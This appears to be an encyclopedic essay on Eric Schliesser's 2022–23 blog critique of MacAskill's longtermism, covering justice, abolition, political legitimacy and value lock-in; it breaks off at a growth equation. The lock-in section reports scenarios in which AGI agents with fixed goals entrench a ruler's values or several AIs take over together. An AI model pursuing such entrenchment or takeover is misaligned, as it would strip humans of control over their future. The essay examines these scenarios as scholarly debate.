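# Eric Schliesser's blog critique of William MacAskill's longtermism

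## The book, the critic and the posts

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill argues for giving far more weight to people who are not yet born. Within months of its publication, Eric Schliesser, a political philosopher at the University of Amsterdam, began criticising MacAskill in a series of blog posts that ran from November 2022 to March 2023. The first post, *A rant on FTX, William MacAskill, and Utilitarianism* (2022), deals mainly with the moral theory behind MacAskill's work. The later posts discuss the book itself and repeatedly return to politics. Schliesser argues that MacAskill wants to change the course of history but says little about the institutions and conflicts through which history changes, or about who gave him and his allies the right to try.

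### The argument of the book

MacAskill teaches philosophy at Oxford and, as Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* notes, is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways of helping others, and acts on them. The economist John Quiggin, commenting under Schliesser's opening post, recalled the movement's early version as simple advice about foreign aid, which was to give to the organisations that achieve the most, regardless of which ones make the donor feel good. Wolfendale's *The Weight of Forever*, a review that Schliesser recommends, presents MacAskill's new book as extending that project to a much larger field.

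The extension is longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill's book is subtitled *A Million-Year View*, which indicates how far ahead "long-term" reaches. Plant explains in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future* that the case for longtermism has three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill calls these premises simple and does not think they are particularly controversial.

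The three premises differ in kind. The first is moral. A commenter on the opening post compared it to the familiar idea that everyone deserves due weight wherever they live, with distance in time replacing distance in space. The second is about numbers. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years and a typical mammal species lasts about a million, so if humans last even that long, most people are still to come. The third is about cause and effect. It matters most in practice, because even if the first two are true, there could be nothing useful for anyone to do. Most of Schliesser's objections concern this third premise.

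The premises lead to a large conclusion when multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that 8 trillion people will live if civilisation survives the next few centuries, and that some project raises the chance of survival by one in a million. In expectation the project is worth 8 million lives, more than almost any charity could hope to save. Such calculations make many readers uneasy, since a tiny and perhaps unmeasurable probability can outweigh nearly any present need. MacAskill does not follow the arithmetic all the way. He calls the long-term future *a* key priority, and Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, acknowledges that the book repeatedly warns against sacrificing present people to an uncertain future. Schliesser's narrower worry is that, even with these warnings, the theory gives no reason to repair the harms that present people already suffer.

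MacAskill describes two ways to make lives go better in the far future. One is to help civilisation survive, and he has chapters on extinction, collapse and technological stagnation. The other is to improve the values by which later people will live. He compares history to molten glass. History can still take many shapes (a claim Schliesser disputes), but it may cool and set into something beautiful or deformed. The setting stands for value lock-in, his term for an event after which one set of values persists for a very long time. He uses "plasticity" for the earlier condition, in which a society's values can still change fairly easily, and "rigidity" for its opposite. He thinks artificial intelligence is the technology most likely to cause lock-in.

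In *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Stein reads MacAskill as urging people to keep society's values open to change, rather than trying to lock in his own before somebody else does, because later generations will probably have more insight. Keeping values open still takes work, and MacAskill's model for that work is the moral entrepreneur, someone who tries, often against ridicule, to change a society's moral views. His chief example is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery. MacAskill had a print of Lay beside his monitor while he wrote, according to a passage that Schliesser (2022) quotes in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*.

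MacAskill's longtermism is connected to utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act or policy is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, and readers often take it for an application of that theory. MacAskill devotes a chapter to population ethics, the study of how to judge actions that affect how many people are born, who they are and how well they live. He calls it crucial for longtermism because it affects how bad the end of civilisation would be. If every additional happy life makes the world better, then the loss from extinction includes the lives of everyone who would have been born, as well as the lives of those who die.

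But a person can want a long future for other reasons. In *Good Breeding, Population Ethics and all that*, Schliesser (2023) argues against MacAskill that someone might want civilisation to continue for the sake of the arts and sciences, or to see the end of hunger, and have no view about the best number of happy people. He also cites the economist Itai Sher, who noticed passages where MacAskill allows for values other than welfare. The point helps longtermists more than Schliesser acknowledges, because if longtermism can be defended without utilitarianism, the faults of utilitarianism discussed in the opening post do not refute it.

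MacAskill also wrote the book to recruit people to longtermism. The reviewer for Prospect reported MacAskill's hope that it would become a movement, and Schliesser finds this aim quite explicit in the first and last chapters. The launch was large. Piper, reviewing *What We Owe The Future*, mentions a place on the New York Times bestseller list, a profile in the New Yorker and advertisements everywhere. She also calls MacAskill's views eccentric even within the movement he founded, so an objection to the book may not apply to longtermists in general.

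### The critic

Schliesser trained in philosophy but works among political scientists, who hired him to do political theory, according to his own profile in Reletter's *My personal Substack*. He works on political philosophy, the history of philosophy and the philosophy of economics, and the posts reflect all three. As a political theorist, he asks what institutions MacAskill has in mind, and holds that any philosophy drawing on many sciences at once needs an explicit social theory to fit the evidence together. As a historian of philosophy, he compares MacAskill's account of abolition with a longer list of anti-slavery thinkers. Because he tries to keep up with the philosophy of economics, Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, also goes back to the economic growth papers behind MacAskill's claims about stagnation and reads what their author said about the model's limits.

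Schliesser describes himself as a friend of markets, at least by the standards of the blog where he writes, and says elsewhere that nobody could accuse him of excessive criticism of liberal democracy. But he distrusts government by experts. During the same winter, Schliesser (2023) argued that handing monetary policy to technocrats at independent central banks had dumbed down the political class, which could now avoid responsibility. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, groups MacAskill's project with other "fundamentally technocratic approaches" to long-range policy. In both cases he objects to people with good intentions and technical skill taking a question out of politics, where those affected could fight over it.

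### The sequence of posts

Schliesser was new to Crooked Timber, a group blog by academics, when the series began. His earliest listed post there, on the decline of the humanities, is dated 29 October 2022 (Schliesser 2022). The rant followed on 13 November, days after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Crary (2023) counts among the biggest funders of effective altruism. He seems not to have read *What We Owe the Future* yet. He was responding to MacAskill's Twitter thread about the collapse, and numerous people told him afterwards that he ought to read the book.

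That origin is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording of the first post. Schliesser wrote it fast, called it a rant, and five days later removed a passage about a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly, who had complained of misrepresentation. Schliesser still thought the paper could be read his way, but accepted that this reading didn't do justice to what Anomaly had meant. He added, correctly, that the passage was only an illustration and that the argument did not depend on it.

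By 24 November Schliesser had also written about the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the book in which Derek Parfit opened up population ethics as a field. Parfit ends by saying that non-religious ethics is still very young, so nobody can yet predict how far it will get. In later posts, Schliesser calls Parfit MacAskill's hero and describes him as much more cautious than MacAskill on social questions.

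Schliesser published Part 1, on the injustice of climate change and on global risks that MacAskill treats as separate although one could easily cause another, on 24 November. In Part 2, two days later, he discussed the history of abolition and asked who authorised MacAskill's movement to shape the future. Part 3, on 5 December, covered value lock-in and the economics of growth. In Part 4, on 13 January 2023, he turned to population ethics and complained about precise estimates of things that nobody can estimate.

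If Part 5 came before the pause that Schliesser dates to mid-January, it must have followed almost at once. He gave two reasons for the pause. The first was that most of his remaining objections concerned genuine uncertainty or metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true, and would interest few people beyond the specialists who already knew them. The second was that longtermists did not seem to understand why they provoked such hostility, and kept saying that their critics misunderstood them. Part 6, published on 3 March 2023, attributes this hostility to moral disagreement. Schliesser argues that people become indignant when others implicate them in ends they find repugnant.

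The rant and five of the six numbered parts ran on Crooked Timber. The Parfit post is missing from the November archive of Crooked Timber (2022), and Part 5 is missing from the blog's later listing of Schliesser's work, so he probably published both on his own blog, Digressions & Impressions. Typepad, which hosted that blog, announced in 2025 that it would shut down at the end of September, according to two of its customers' posts, Light On Dark Water's *The end is near very near* (2025) and Raptor Velocity's *End of the end of an era*. The original pages are presumably gone.

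### Ground rules and concessions

Schliesser set two ground rules at the start of Part 1 and repeated them in Part 2. He would leave aside the good that effective altruists have done outside longtermism, which he called "mostly wonderful stuff" and undeserving of cynicism. He would also leave aside MacAskill's association with FTX, because he had already said what he wanted to about it. He kept the first rule better than the second. In the sentence that stated the second, he also reminded any longtermists who might comment that their community had benefited directly from fraud, and then wondered whether, for some consequentialists (people who judge acts by their results), the two rules might cancel each other out.

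The first rule reflects a distinction he had drawn in the rant, where he called himself a fan of effective altruism and a critic of longtermism. So evidence that the movement has saved lives through, say, malaria charities doesn't answer his critique, because he has already granted it.

Schliesser also credited MacAskill with asking very interesting social questions and drawing on examples from widely separated periods, and he was happy to see this as a possible future for philosophy. He found MacAskill an engaging writer and never doubted his good intentions, although he pointed out in Part 2 that noble intentions count for nothing in a consequentialist framework. He sent readers to a review by the philosopher Kieran Setiya for objections to MacAskill's theory of value, leaving himself free to concentrate on politics and evidence.

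Schliesser's most consequential concession is that a book meant to build a movement does not have to meet the standards of a journal article. One commenter under Part 1 was puzzled by this and asked whether it meant that a writer may talk nonsense while trying to win converts. Schliesser had put off discussing public philosophy and movement building until a later post, but the concession seems right about completeness. It even weakens some of his own complaints. In Part 2 he faults MacAskill for showing no interest in the ancient Cynics or the early Stoics, an interest one might expect of a scholarly history of abolition but hardly of a popular book. The concession does not excuse weak evidence for a claim that matters to the argument. If anything, a writer who hopes readers will change their politics and their giving has more reason to get such claims right, because people will act on them.

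In Part 1 Schliesser also distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic criticism. His complaint about injustice is extrinsic because it appeals to a concern outside MacAskill's project, so a committed longtermist could remain unmoved by it. His complaint about linked risks is intrinsic. Anyone who wants to protect the long-term future needs to know whether a breakdown in international cooperation would also halt decarbonisation, so a mistake about this is a mistake by MacAskill's own standards, which makes this kind of objection harder for him to dismiss.

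MacAskill does not appear to have answered any of the posts. He is absent from the comment threads under Parts 1 and 6, although Schliesser took part in both. Replies to Schliesser therefore have to come from other philosophers, his commenters and MacAskill's book itself. The commenters are of limited help, because most of those under Part 1 were much harsher about longtermism than Schliesser was. One asked why anybody should spend time on the book at all, and Schliesser answered that MacAskill was, like it or not, at the centre of a growing and influential social movement.

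## Institutions, political conflict and the authority to shape the future

### Climate change and linked risks

Part 1 opens with a passage from MacAskill's chapter on the collapse of civilisation. MacAskill admits that nobody really knows what would happen if the world warmed by seven to ten degrees, because most research stops at five. He expects heat and drought to do enormous harm in poor tropical countries, and calls this "a colossal injustice" because those countries have contributed least to climate change. But he finds it hard to see how even this much warming could lead directly to collapse. Farming would suffer in the tropics, but frozen land at higher latitudes would thaw, richer countries would adapt, and temperate regions would cope fairly well.

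According to Schliesser, MacAskill confronts injustice nowhere else in the book. Schliesser gives three reasons for this. First, possible future people are so numerous that their interests outweigh those of the living. Second, a purely forward-looking theory disregards past wrongs and treats compensation as an inefficient use of money. Third, the "we" whom MacAskill addresses does not include the people who would suffer.

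Schmidt and Barrett's *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (2023) offers longtermists a partial reply. Pandemics harm disadvantaged people most, so preventing pandemics serves justice now. Unjust institutions also tend to persist because the people who benefit from them shape the rules, which gives longtermists a reason to reform them. But this argument treats injustice as important only to the extent that it damages the future, so it gives no reason to compensate a flooded village if the money changes nothing in later centuries. A longtermist can supply that reason only by also accepting ordinary duties of justice, which MacAskill's weaker version of longtermism allows.

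Schliesser's second complaint is about MacAskill's probabilities. MacAskill says decarbonisation could stall through a breakdown in international coordination or a long technological stagnation, and puts the chance of each at about one in three. Schliesser objects that MacAskill treats the two as independent. He adds that MacAskill's 1 per cent estimate for engineered pandemics looks optimistic beside the 23 per cent chance MacAskill reports of a third world war by 2050, since a war would make other disasters more likely.

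If two risks each have a one in three chance of happening and are independent, there is a one in nine chance that both happen and a five in nine chance that at least one does. If they always happened together, both figures would be one in three. Linking the risks therefore makes it up to three times as likely that both happen, but less likely that decarbonisation stalls, if either one is enough to stall it. The link alone also does not show that the 1 per cent estimate for pandemics is too low, because that estimate could already include pandemics that a war would cause.

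Schliesser has found a gap more than an error. MacAskill himself says that great-power war raises many other risks, but he doesn't explain how. An explanation would have to deal with states, treaties and international organisations, which he mostly refers to as "the international system" without discussing them further.

### The abolition of slavery

The same gap appears in the history that MacAskill uses as a model. He says that a full account of abolition would need its own book and would cover the resistance of enslaved people and the work of campaigners such as Frederick Douglass and Harriet Tubman. He asks only whether abolition was contingent, meaning that it might easily not have happened, so he looks for the parts that are hard to explain. Following the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, he finds it unsurprising that enslaved people resisted slavery, but puzzling that people who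 benefited from it turned against it and that a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early 1800s and in no earlier slave society. He attributes much of this to a small group of Quakers, the most striking of whom was Benjamin Lay.

Schliesser complains that MacAskill's narrative credits the end of slavery to moral change rather than to revolution, war and money. He notes that MacAskill does not mention Toussaint Louverture or Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who led the Haitian revolution, or John Brown or Lincoln. The revolution appears mostly in endnotes, and Schliesser recalls no mention of the US Civil War. He also objects that MacAskill leaves out the buying off of slaveowners, to whom the British government paid £20 million after Parliament voted for abolition in 1833.

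MacAskill's reason partly answers this objection. Slaves resisted in many societies, so resistance alone cannot explain why one of those societies abolished slavery. But by the same test, he should have included Haiti in his account. Revolts were common but almost never ended slavery across a whole country, so Haiti is at least as surprising as the Quakers.

The larger difficulty is that MacAskill goes on to recommend the abolitionists as an inspiration for *how* to make moral change, and praises a modern animal-welfare campaign under the slogan "Revolutionary beliefs; cooperative behaviour." Readers who want to repeat a success need to know everything it depended on, including the unsurprising parts. If abolition took persuasion, costly revolts and a payment to slave owners, those who learn only about persuasion are missing part of the method.

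One commenter under Part 2 accepted that moral entrepreneurs are not enough and asked whether they are ever necessary. Schliesser had partly answered this in the post, where he wrote that the world does need peaceful moral entrepreneurs but doesn't only need them. That puts him closer to MacAskill than his tone suggests. MacAskill may have had good reason to avoid discussing violence, since it would be dangerous to tell readers that trillions of lives may depend on them and also teach them that force is how great wrongs end. But he could have discussed political parties, courts, strikes and compensation without that danger.

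### World government and MacAskill's later work

Schliesser finds a further tension in MacAskill's treatment of world government. MacAskill is wary of it because a single global culture might suppress valuable practices, and in the same discussion he praises military rivalry for the technology it produces. Two chapters earlier, he worried that a great-power war could lead to human extinction. The two views are compatible, since rivalry can have both a benefit and a cost. But a reader who accepts both will want to know how states could compete without fighting, and MacAskill doesn't propose an arrangement that would allow this.

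The charge of neglect applies more to the book than to its author. Schmidt and Barrett cite a 2021 paper on institutions for future generations that MacAskill wrote with Tyler John. Since then he has moved to Forethought, a research organisation, and written much more about government. In his 2025 Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, he calls for work to prevent autocracy after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. One of his approaches is to stop democracies from turning autocratic. His summary, Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?*, explains the fear of autocracy by arguing that human labour would soon lose its value and that whoever could pay for the most computing would have the most thinking power.

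Forethought's page *William MacAskill* lists a series of his articles from January 2026 on an international AGI project and a global convention to govern very rapid progress in AI. The series also covers world government, but MacAskill calls *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) work in progress and says there that he doesn't currently plan to pursue the subject.

So institutions have a larger place in his recent work, though it is less clear whether he has a theory of them. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) credit him with concrete proposals, such as guarding against AI-enabled coups and extending the rule of law to space. But they think longtermists, including MacAskill, still pay too little attention to how institutions behave over time. One of their examples is the "long reflection", a period of safety in which humanity would debate what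 a good future is before doing anything irreversible. At 3 per cent growth a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries. A reflection lasting two centuries could prepare for such a change only by first preventing it, and Goldstein and Salib ask what policies that would take.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader goal. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he describes this goal as a society that does not know its final destination but is well placed to find a good one. His provisional list of conditions includes well-structured public deliberation and good ways of making decisions. He leaves a concrete description to later essays and names no legislature, court or voting rule.

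### A defence of leaving politics alone

Freiman (2025) offers another defense of effective altruists in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, arguing that they are often right to work outside politics. He imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while the townspeople build a fence around it. A volunteer should be a lifeguard, because one more lifeguard will save several children, while one more builder will make no difference to the fence. Freiman compares giving to a malaria charity to lifeguarding, and most political activism to joining the builders. Where political work would do the most good, effective altruism already recommends it.

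This is a strong answer to critics who want individual donors to take up revolutionary politics, but a weaker defence of MacAskill's book, because MacAskill is trying to recruit a movement with enough builders to make a difference. Freiman accepts that leaders of organisations may have a duty to coordinate donors, for example through pledges that take effect only when the total reaches a set threshold. His case also stipulates that the extra builder is useless, whereas in real politics somebody has to work that out, and needs to understand institutions to do so. Nobody can directly rescue people who will live in a thousand years, as a lifeguard would, so every project on their behalf is more like building the fence.

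### Who authorised the movement?

Schliesser ends Part 2 by objecting that MacAskill never explains what gives him and "his fellow self-elect" the authority to act as philosophical legislators of the future. This objection would apply even to a longtermist with an excellent theory of institutions. In Part 6, Schliesser puts it more carefully, writing that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal but that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's partial legislator without the consent of living or future people.

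Schliesser argues that shaping the values by which later people will live is a kind of legislation, and that legislation needs authorisation from the people it binds. On his account, MacAskill's movement lacks this authorisation, because living people have not given it and unborn people cannot.

The first step is the weakest. MacAskill's book binds nobody, since readers can reject it, as Schliesser did, and anyone can write a competing one. Lay had no mandate either, and few people now think he needed one. If trying to change other people's values required their consent, every preacher, reformer and political philosopher would be at fault.

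Later generations can normally repeal laws and abandon values. Schmidt and Barrett report the political theorist Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments therefore do not rule future people at all. But MacAskill thinks values may become locked in. If he is right, persuasion would become more like legislation, because whoever wins the argument before then will bind people who cannot reopen it. MacAskill's premise therefore strengthens the charge against him, but Schliesser doubts the premise, so he can make the charge only conditionally.

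MacAskill's best reply is that his book, as Stein reads it, is open to the judgment of later generations. In a passage that Schliesser quotes, MacAskill says that removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be even better than locking in open-minded values. This answers the suspicion that he wants to make his own values permanent, but it doesn't settle the question of authority, because preventing lock-in requires somebody to have the power to stop others from bringing it about.

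Money and access to government also matter, because they can help a movement turn arguments that people were free to ignore into regulations that bind them. A movement with rich donors can pay for the research, staff and meetings that bring its concerns to ministers, while most people who disagree with it cannot. Its proposals may still be legitimate, since elected legislators decide whether to adopt them, but it is then very important that the public can see what the movement is asking for.

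Freiman recommends neglected causes such as pandemic prevention partly because voters are unlikely to oppose a small change they won't notice in how a federal budget of more than $6 trillion is spent. Reformers who count on voters not noticing haven't obtained their consent, even though most voters would probably approve of preventing pandemics. This is close to what Schliesser dislikes about technocratic policy in general.

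### Conscience and moral pluralism

In Part 6 Schliesser bases his explanation of the hostility to longtermists on a book that isn't about longtermism, *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas. Kukathas argues that people's basic interest lies less in choosing their own ends than in not having to serve ends they find repugnant. He thinks the worst fate a person can suffer is having to act against conscience. Schliesser needs only the weaker claim that becoming implicated in repugnant ends is very bad. He believes the word "conscience" never occurs in MacAskill's book, which is odd given that its hero is Lay.

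MacAskill wants to preserve a plurality of values, and he hopes that the values guiding the future will be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Schliesser replies that accepting moral pluralism, the lasting fact of deep disagreement about what is good and right, demands more than this, and at a minimum means tolerating people who are closed-minded and want no moral experiments. For example, MacAskill has a reason to preserve a religious community that regards its moral code as complete, because it is one source of ideas among many, but he hopes that outlooks like its own will not prevail. Its members may reasonably doubt that he is on their side. Schliesser's own example is human enhancement, where he expects MacAskill's views to offend many consciences.

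Schliesser predicts that longtermism will provoke indignation, which people feel when a project violates their conscience or when its leaders seem to overlook them. Citing Machiavelli and Spinoza, he says that such indignation leads to political resistance "and worse". He counts this backlash among longtermism's political and inductive risks. Inductive risk is the risk of harm from acting on a theory that turns out to be wrong.

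The prediction is plausible, but Schliesser offers little evidence for it. The angry comments under his posts come from people who chose to read a critic of longtermism, so they may not be representative. Indignation doesn't show that reformers are wrong, since slaveowners were indignant at abolitionists, but it does mean reformers need a plan for opposition, especially if they want their movement to last for generations.

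The appeal to conscience also has a limit. People become implicated in longtermism when a government spends their taxes on it or writes it into law, not merely by hearing about it, and governments routinely do this to dissenters, as when pacifists pay for armies. Schliesser writes about consent and disagreement, but he offers no theory of who should have a vote, how representatives should weigh the future, or when a majority may overrule a minority's conscience. If every policy needed everyone's consent, the climate reparations he mentions in Part 1 would fail too, because many taxpayers would object to them.

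Goldstein and Salib supply some of what is missing. In their account, voting lets groups with conflicting values influence decisions, deliberative bodies work out compromises, and rights protect minorities. Goldstein and Salib expect all three to matter more in the far future, when people may disagree more widely. Both Schliesser and MacAskill could accept all of this.

### Can longtermist institutions be democratic?

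Schmidt and Barrett think that longtermism and democracy can probably be reconciled. They discuss institutional longtermism, the view that institutions should be judged in significant part by their very long-term effects. They say that almost no political philosophy has engaged with longtermism, which they call a striking gap. This supports Schliesser's complaint from the side of political philosophy. They also admit that the conflict with legitimacy seems stark. Common theories of legitimacy require citizens' consent, a fair democratic procedure, or laws that the state can justify to all reasonable people. Most citizens have not consented to longtermist priorities, voted for them or agreed with them.

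Schmidt and Barrett suggest several ways to ease the conflict. Some priorities might pass the ordinary tests of legitimacy, because extinction would kill present people too, and in one survey most lawyers and laypeople said that the law should protect future people much more than it does. Very high stakes might also widen what a state may legitimately do, as in an emergency. Schmidt and Barrett doubt that most theorists would accept this, and warn that a permanent emergency would risk the totalitarian capture that longtermists fear. More radically, states might have to justify themselves to future people as well, in which case ignoring the future would be illegitimate. The first suggestion is the most secure because it needs no new theory of legitimacy, but it covers only policies that present people can already accept.

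They are more confident about democracy's results. Democracies seem to fight each other less, and the one attempt they know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. The correlation is encouraging but not decisive, since most rich countries are democracies and wealth might explain some of it.

Gregory and Maheshwari, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reply that the reconciliation fails. They argue that longtermist institutions would need to be permanent, make irreversible decisions, give authority to experts, resist pressure from voters and rank future people above present ones, whereas democracy needs regular elections, majorities that can reverse earlier decisions, officials who answer to the people living under them, and an open future. If the citizens of 2025 entrenched rules on AI safety that only a 90 per cent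 majority could change, the citizens of 2075 might think the rules harmful and still have to live with them. Replacing enough features of democracy in this way, they say, would end it even if elections continued.

Gregory and Maheshwari's list of requirements is too strong. As a commenter on the post observed, a longtermist might *like* a rule that 90 per cent of voters cannot change, but a rule that an ordinary majority can repeal may still do good. Longtermists can give the future significant weight without putting it first in every conflict, and anyone who fears value lock-in has a reason to keep decisions reversible. *Institutional innovations for future generations*, by Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, discusses milder ways to make democracies more forward-looking, including constitutional provisions, parliamentary reforms and independent advisory bodies. MacAskill gives Gregory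 and Maheshwari some support in Forethought's essay on viatopia, where he wants viatopia's structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He doesn't say how voters would change a structure that turned out badly.

Gregory and Maheshwari are more convincing when they doubt that weak institutions can protect the future. A government can ignore an advisory council, or cut its budget in the next recession. Freiman calls the underlying problem a Catch-22, because the short-sightedness that makes longtermist reforms necessary also makes voters and politicians unlikely to adopt them. Longtermists who keep to democratic means will have to persuade one majority after another and will sometimes fail.

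## Value lock-in and long-range forecasts

MacAskill thinks the time for persuasion may run out because a society's values can harden. In Part 3, Schliesser examines three claims behind this urgency: society is relatively plastic now, people can shape its future values, and history tends to move from early plasticity to later rigidity. The second claim depends on the third. The history of abolition suggests that a campaign can help change values, but a longtermist also needs the change to last. As a commenter under Part 2 pointed out, people in a thousand years can reverse today's reforms if they are just as free to change things.

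### Plasticity and the Hundred Schools

MacAskill supports the first claim by comparing the present with ancient China. During the Hundred Schools of Thought period, Confucians and their rivals competed for influence, and Chinese philosophical culture could have developed in many ways. By the Song dynasty, more than a thousand years later, it had become fixed. MacAskill thinks the whole world is now in a similar early period, in which many moral worldviews compete and none has yet won.

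Schliesser objects that MacAskill offers no measure of plasticity and little evidence that the present is unusually plastic. He adds that MacAskill undermines this claim by writing elsewhere of "homogeneity" and a "single global culture". One commenter thought the world was far more diverse before European colonisation. Another recalled that David Graeber and David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything*, call the present politically "stuck" compared with prehistory. This commenter complained that they offer no measure either.

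The homogeneity objection is weaker than it looks, because diversity and plasticity are different. A country with three entrenched religions is diverse but rigid, and people who mostly agree might still change their views quickly. MacAskill could therefore say that the world is becoming more uniform but can still change. However, his comparison with China relies on competition between worldviews as the sign of plasticity, so he needs other evidence if that competition is fading. He could have looked at how fast attitudes change in surveys, or how often people leave their parents' religion.

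Schliesser replies to the Chinese example that, as he reminds his students, historians also call the age of the Hundred Schools the Warring States period. Renaissance Italy, and perhaps India in the time of the political thinker Kautilya, also combined intellectual fertility with constant war among small states. He infers that the absence of empire helps diverse values survive. He doesn't think war is necessary for this, and mentions other explanations, such as Max Weber's view that pluralism comes from an advanced division of labour.

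Like Schliesser, Happier World's *What is value lock-in*, a video script based on MacAskill's book, presents the Hundred Schools as a product of the conflict. Three examples chosen because they were both violent and creative cannot show that political division causes creativity. But Schliesser's explanation fits the end of the Chinese example well, because conquest and government patronage did much to entrench values there. Qin conquered its rivals in 221 BC, and Confucianism became dominant under the Han dynasty that soon followed.

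Schliesser concludes that anyone who values plasticity should study the institutions that prevent empire, and calls MacAskill "thoroughly uninterested" in them. This is an overstatement, because MacAskill has suggested a way to prevent empire. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes his suggestion of international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. The suggestion is only a sketch, and it is unclear who would enforce such a limit against a very populous country.

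The Chinese example gives the third claim only limited support. According to the unofficial *Short summary of What We Owe The Future*, Confucianism rose unexpectedly from relative obscurity and stayed influential for more than a thousand years. But China abolished its Confucian civil service examinations in 1905 and its monarchy a few years later. MacAskill says only that change became much harder, not impossible. To extend his argument from a thousand years to millions, he needs something that ancient empires lacked.

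### How artificial intelligence might lock values in

For MacAskill, that something is AGI. In the passages Hanson quotes, he argues that people can copy software exactly, so an AGI could outlast any machine that runs it. A ruler could build AGI agents that share the ruler's goals, write a fixed plan for the future into them, or perhaps upload a human mind. Such agents would not age or die, which removes one of the ways regimes have usually lost their original purpose. If one value system also became dominant worldwide, no competitor would be left to displace it.

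Schliesser replies that technology need not make values more uniform. MacAskill compares AGI to writing, which let ideas last for thousands of years, but writing also greatly increased the number of ideas in circulation. Rival armies can use the same weapons for opposite ends. This objection is good against the analogy but weaker against the argument, because MacAskill's scenario depends on somebody using AGI to hold power, and AGI agents, unlike books, might punish people who disagree with them.

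Hanson goes further in questioning whether long life would keep values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, but their values still change. Software can also last indefinitely, but programmers keep altering it and it tends to decay. Immortality doesn't bring world domination either, since many immortal agents could compete. Hanson therefore thinks MacAskill's argument requires a single power that keeps its values fixed and takes over everything, and he doubts that this will happen unless one AI improves extremely fast. MacAskill answers that the improvement need not be so sudden and that many AIs could take over together, but Hanson complains that MacAskill doesn't show how.

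Some people who rely on lock-in have also admitted that the case for it was thin. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, called his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. Its only support was a set of informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, not a detailed technical report. Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman later wrote a fuller account, *AGI and Lock-in*, which Forethought's page *Carl Shulman* dates to October 2022.

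That is almost certainly the paper Schliesser quotes in Part 3. According to the quoted sentence, an AGI-based institution could pursue its aims for at least millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser concludes that the danger presupposes something close to world peace, and he finds it utopian to expect that from great powers under the stress of climate change.

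But the sentence describes one set of conditions that would be enough for lock-in, and doesn't rule out others. MacAskill writes that conquest "may well be the most likely" path to a single dominant value system, and he worries that countries racing to build AGI might use military force to stay ahead. Schliesser should have noticed this, because earlier in the same post he observes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in resulted from conquest. Lock-in also doesn't require a single winner. MacAskill's definition, as quoted in Reason, also covers a "set of value systems", so a permanent stalemate between several powers would count.

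A weaker version of Schliesser's objection survives, which is that whoever wins must hold power against rebels at home and rivals abroad for far longer than any empire has lasted. The quoted sentence avoids this problem by assuming that the great powers have already agreed. The argument most needs a theory of politics in the case of a conqueror, who would have to solve the problem.

In Part 4, Schliesser also objects to MacAskill's claim that one could not reasonably put the chance of AGI within fifty years below 10 per cent, citing it as an estimate made with "incredible precision and confidence". MacAskill does state it confidently, but the figure is a minimum, so it is hardly precise. By late 2026 forecasters were mostly arguing about whether AGI was a few years or a couple of decades away, which makes MacAskill's minimum look cautious.

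One cautious number does not settle the general dispute over whether such numbers mean anything. Schliesser appeals to John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that nobody had a scientific basis for calculating the probability of a European war or the rate of interest twenty years later. MacAskill usually answers that "uncertainty cuts both ways", since a technology may also arrive sooner than people expect. He is right that ignorance is no reason to ignore a danger, but it doesn't support any particular number either. An estimate like this should be presented with its evidence so that readers can judge how much to trust it.

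### Is MacAskill on "team lock-in"?

Schliesser remarks that value lock-in has historically been the project of conquerors and religious monopolists, or "team evil", and that one might hope MacAskill would learn not to join "team lock-in". This is unfair as an account of what MacAskill wants, since he would prefer to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, as Schliesser himself later reported. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill says that people today are very far from the moral truth and should not lock in their Western values. He imagines a world in which the Nazis won the war and their descendants congratulated themselves on their moral progress.

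The charge is stronger against MacAskill's methods. He describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He argues that unchecked competition between cultures would favour those with the greatest military power and the strongest wish to eliminate rivals. He therefore wants rules that limit such competition and make room for the long reflection.

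In his review on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replies that a central power strong enough to enforce those rules could itself fix values permanently, and says MacAskill doesn't even consider the danger. A smaller version of this problem arises when a constitution protects free speech from abolition by any later majority. Drafters usually address it by dividing power among courts, legislatures and regions, and by allowing amendments. MacAskill needs similar safeguards for the whole world, and he has not shown that his approach would keep values open as he intends.

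### Jones's model of growth

MacAskill fears that technological progress may stall. The unofficial summary compares a stalled civilisation to a climber stuck on a cliff in worsening weather, who is in more danger staying still than continuing to the top. A civilisation that stopped making progress when it already had nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would remain exposed to them for longer.

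His evidence comes partly from Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth*, asks what happens when people create new ideas, ideas become harder to find, and the population shrinks. His equation for the growth rate of ideas is:

growth rate of A = α × N^λ × A^(−β)
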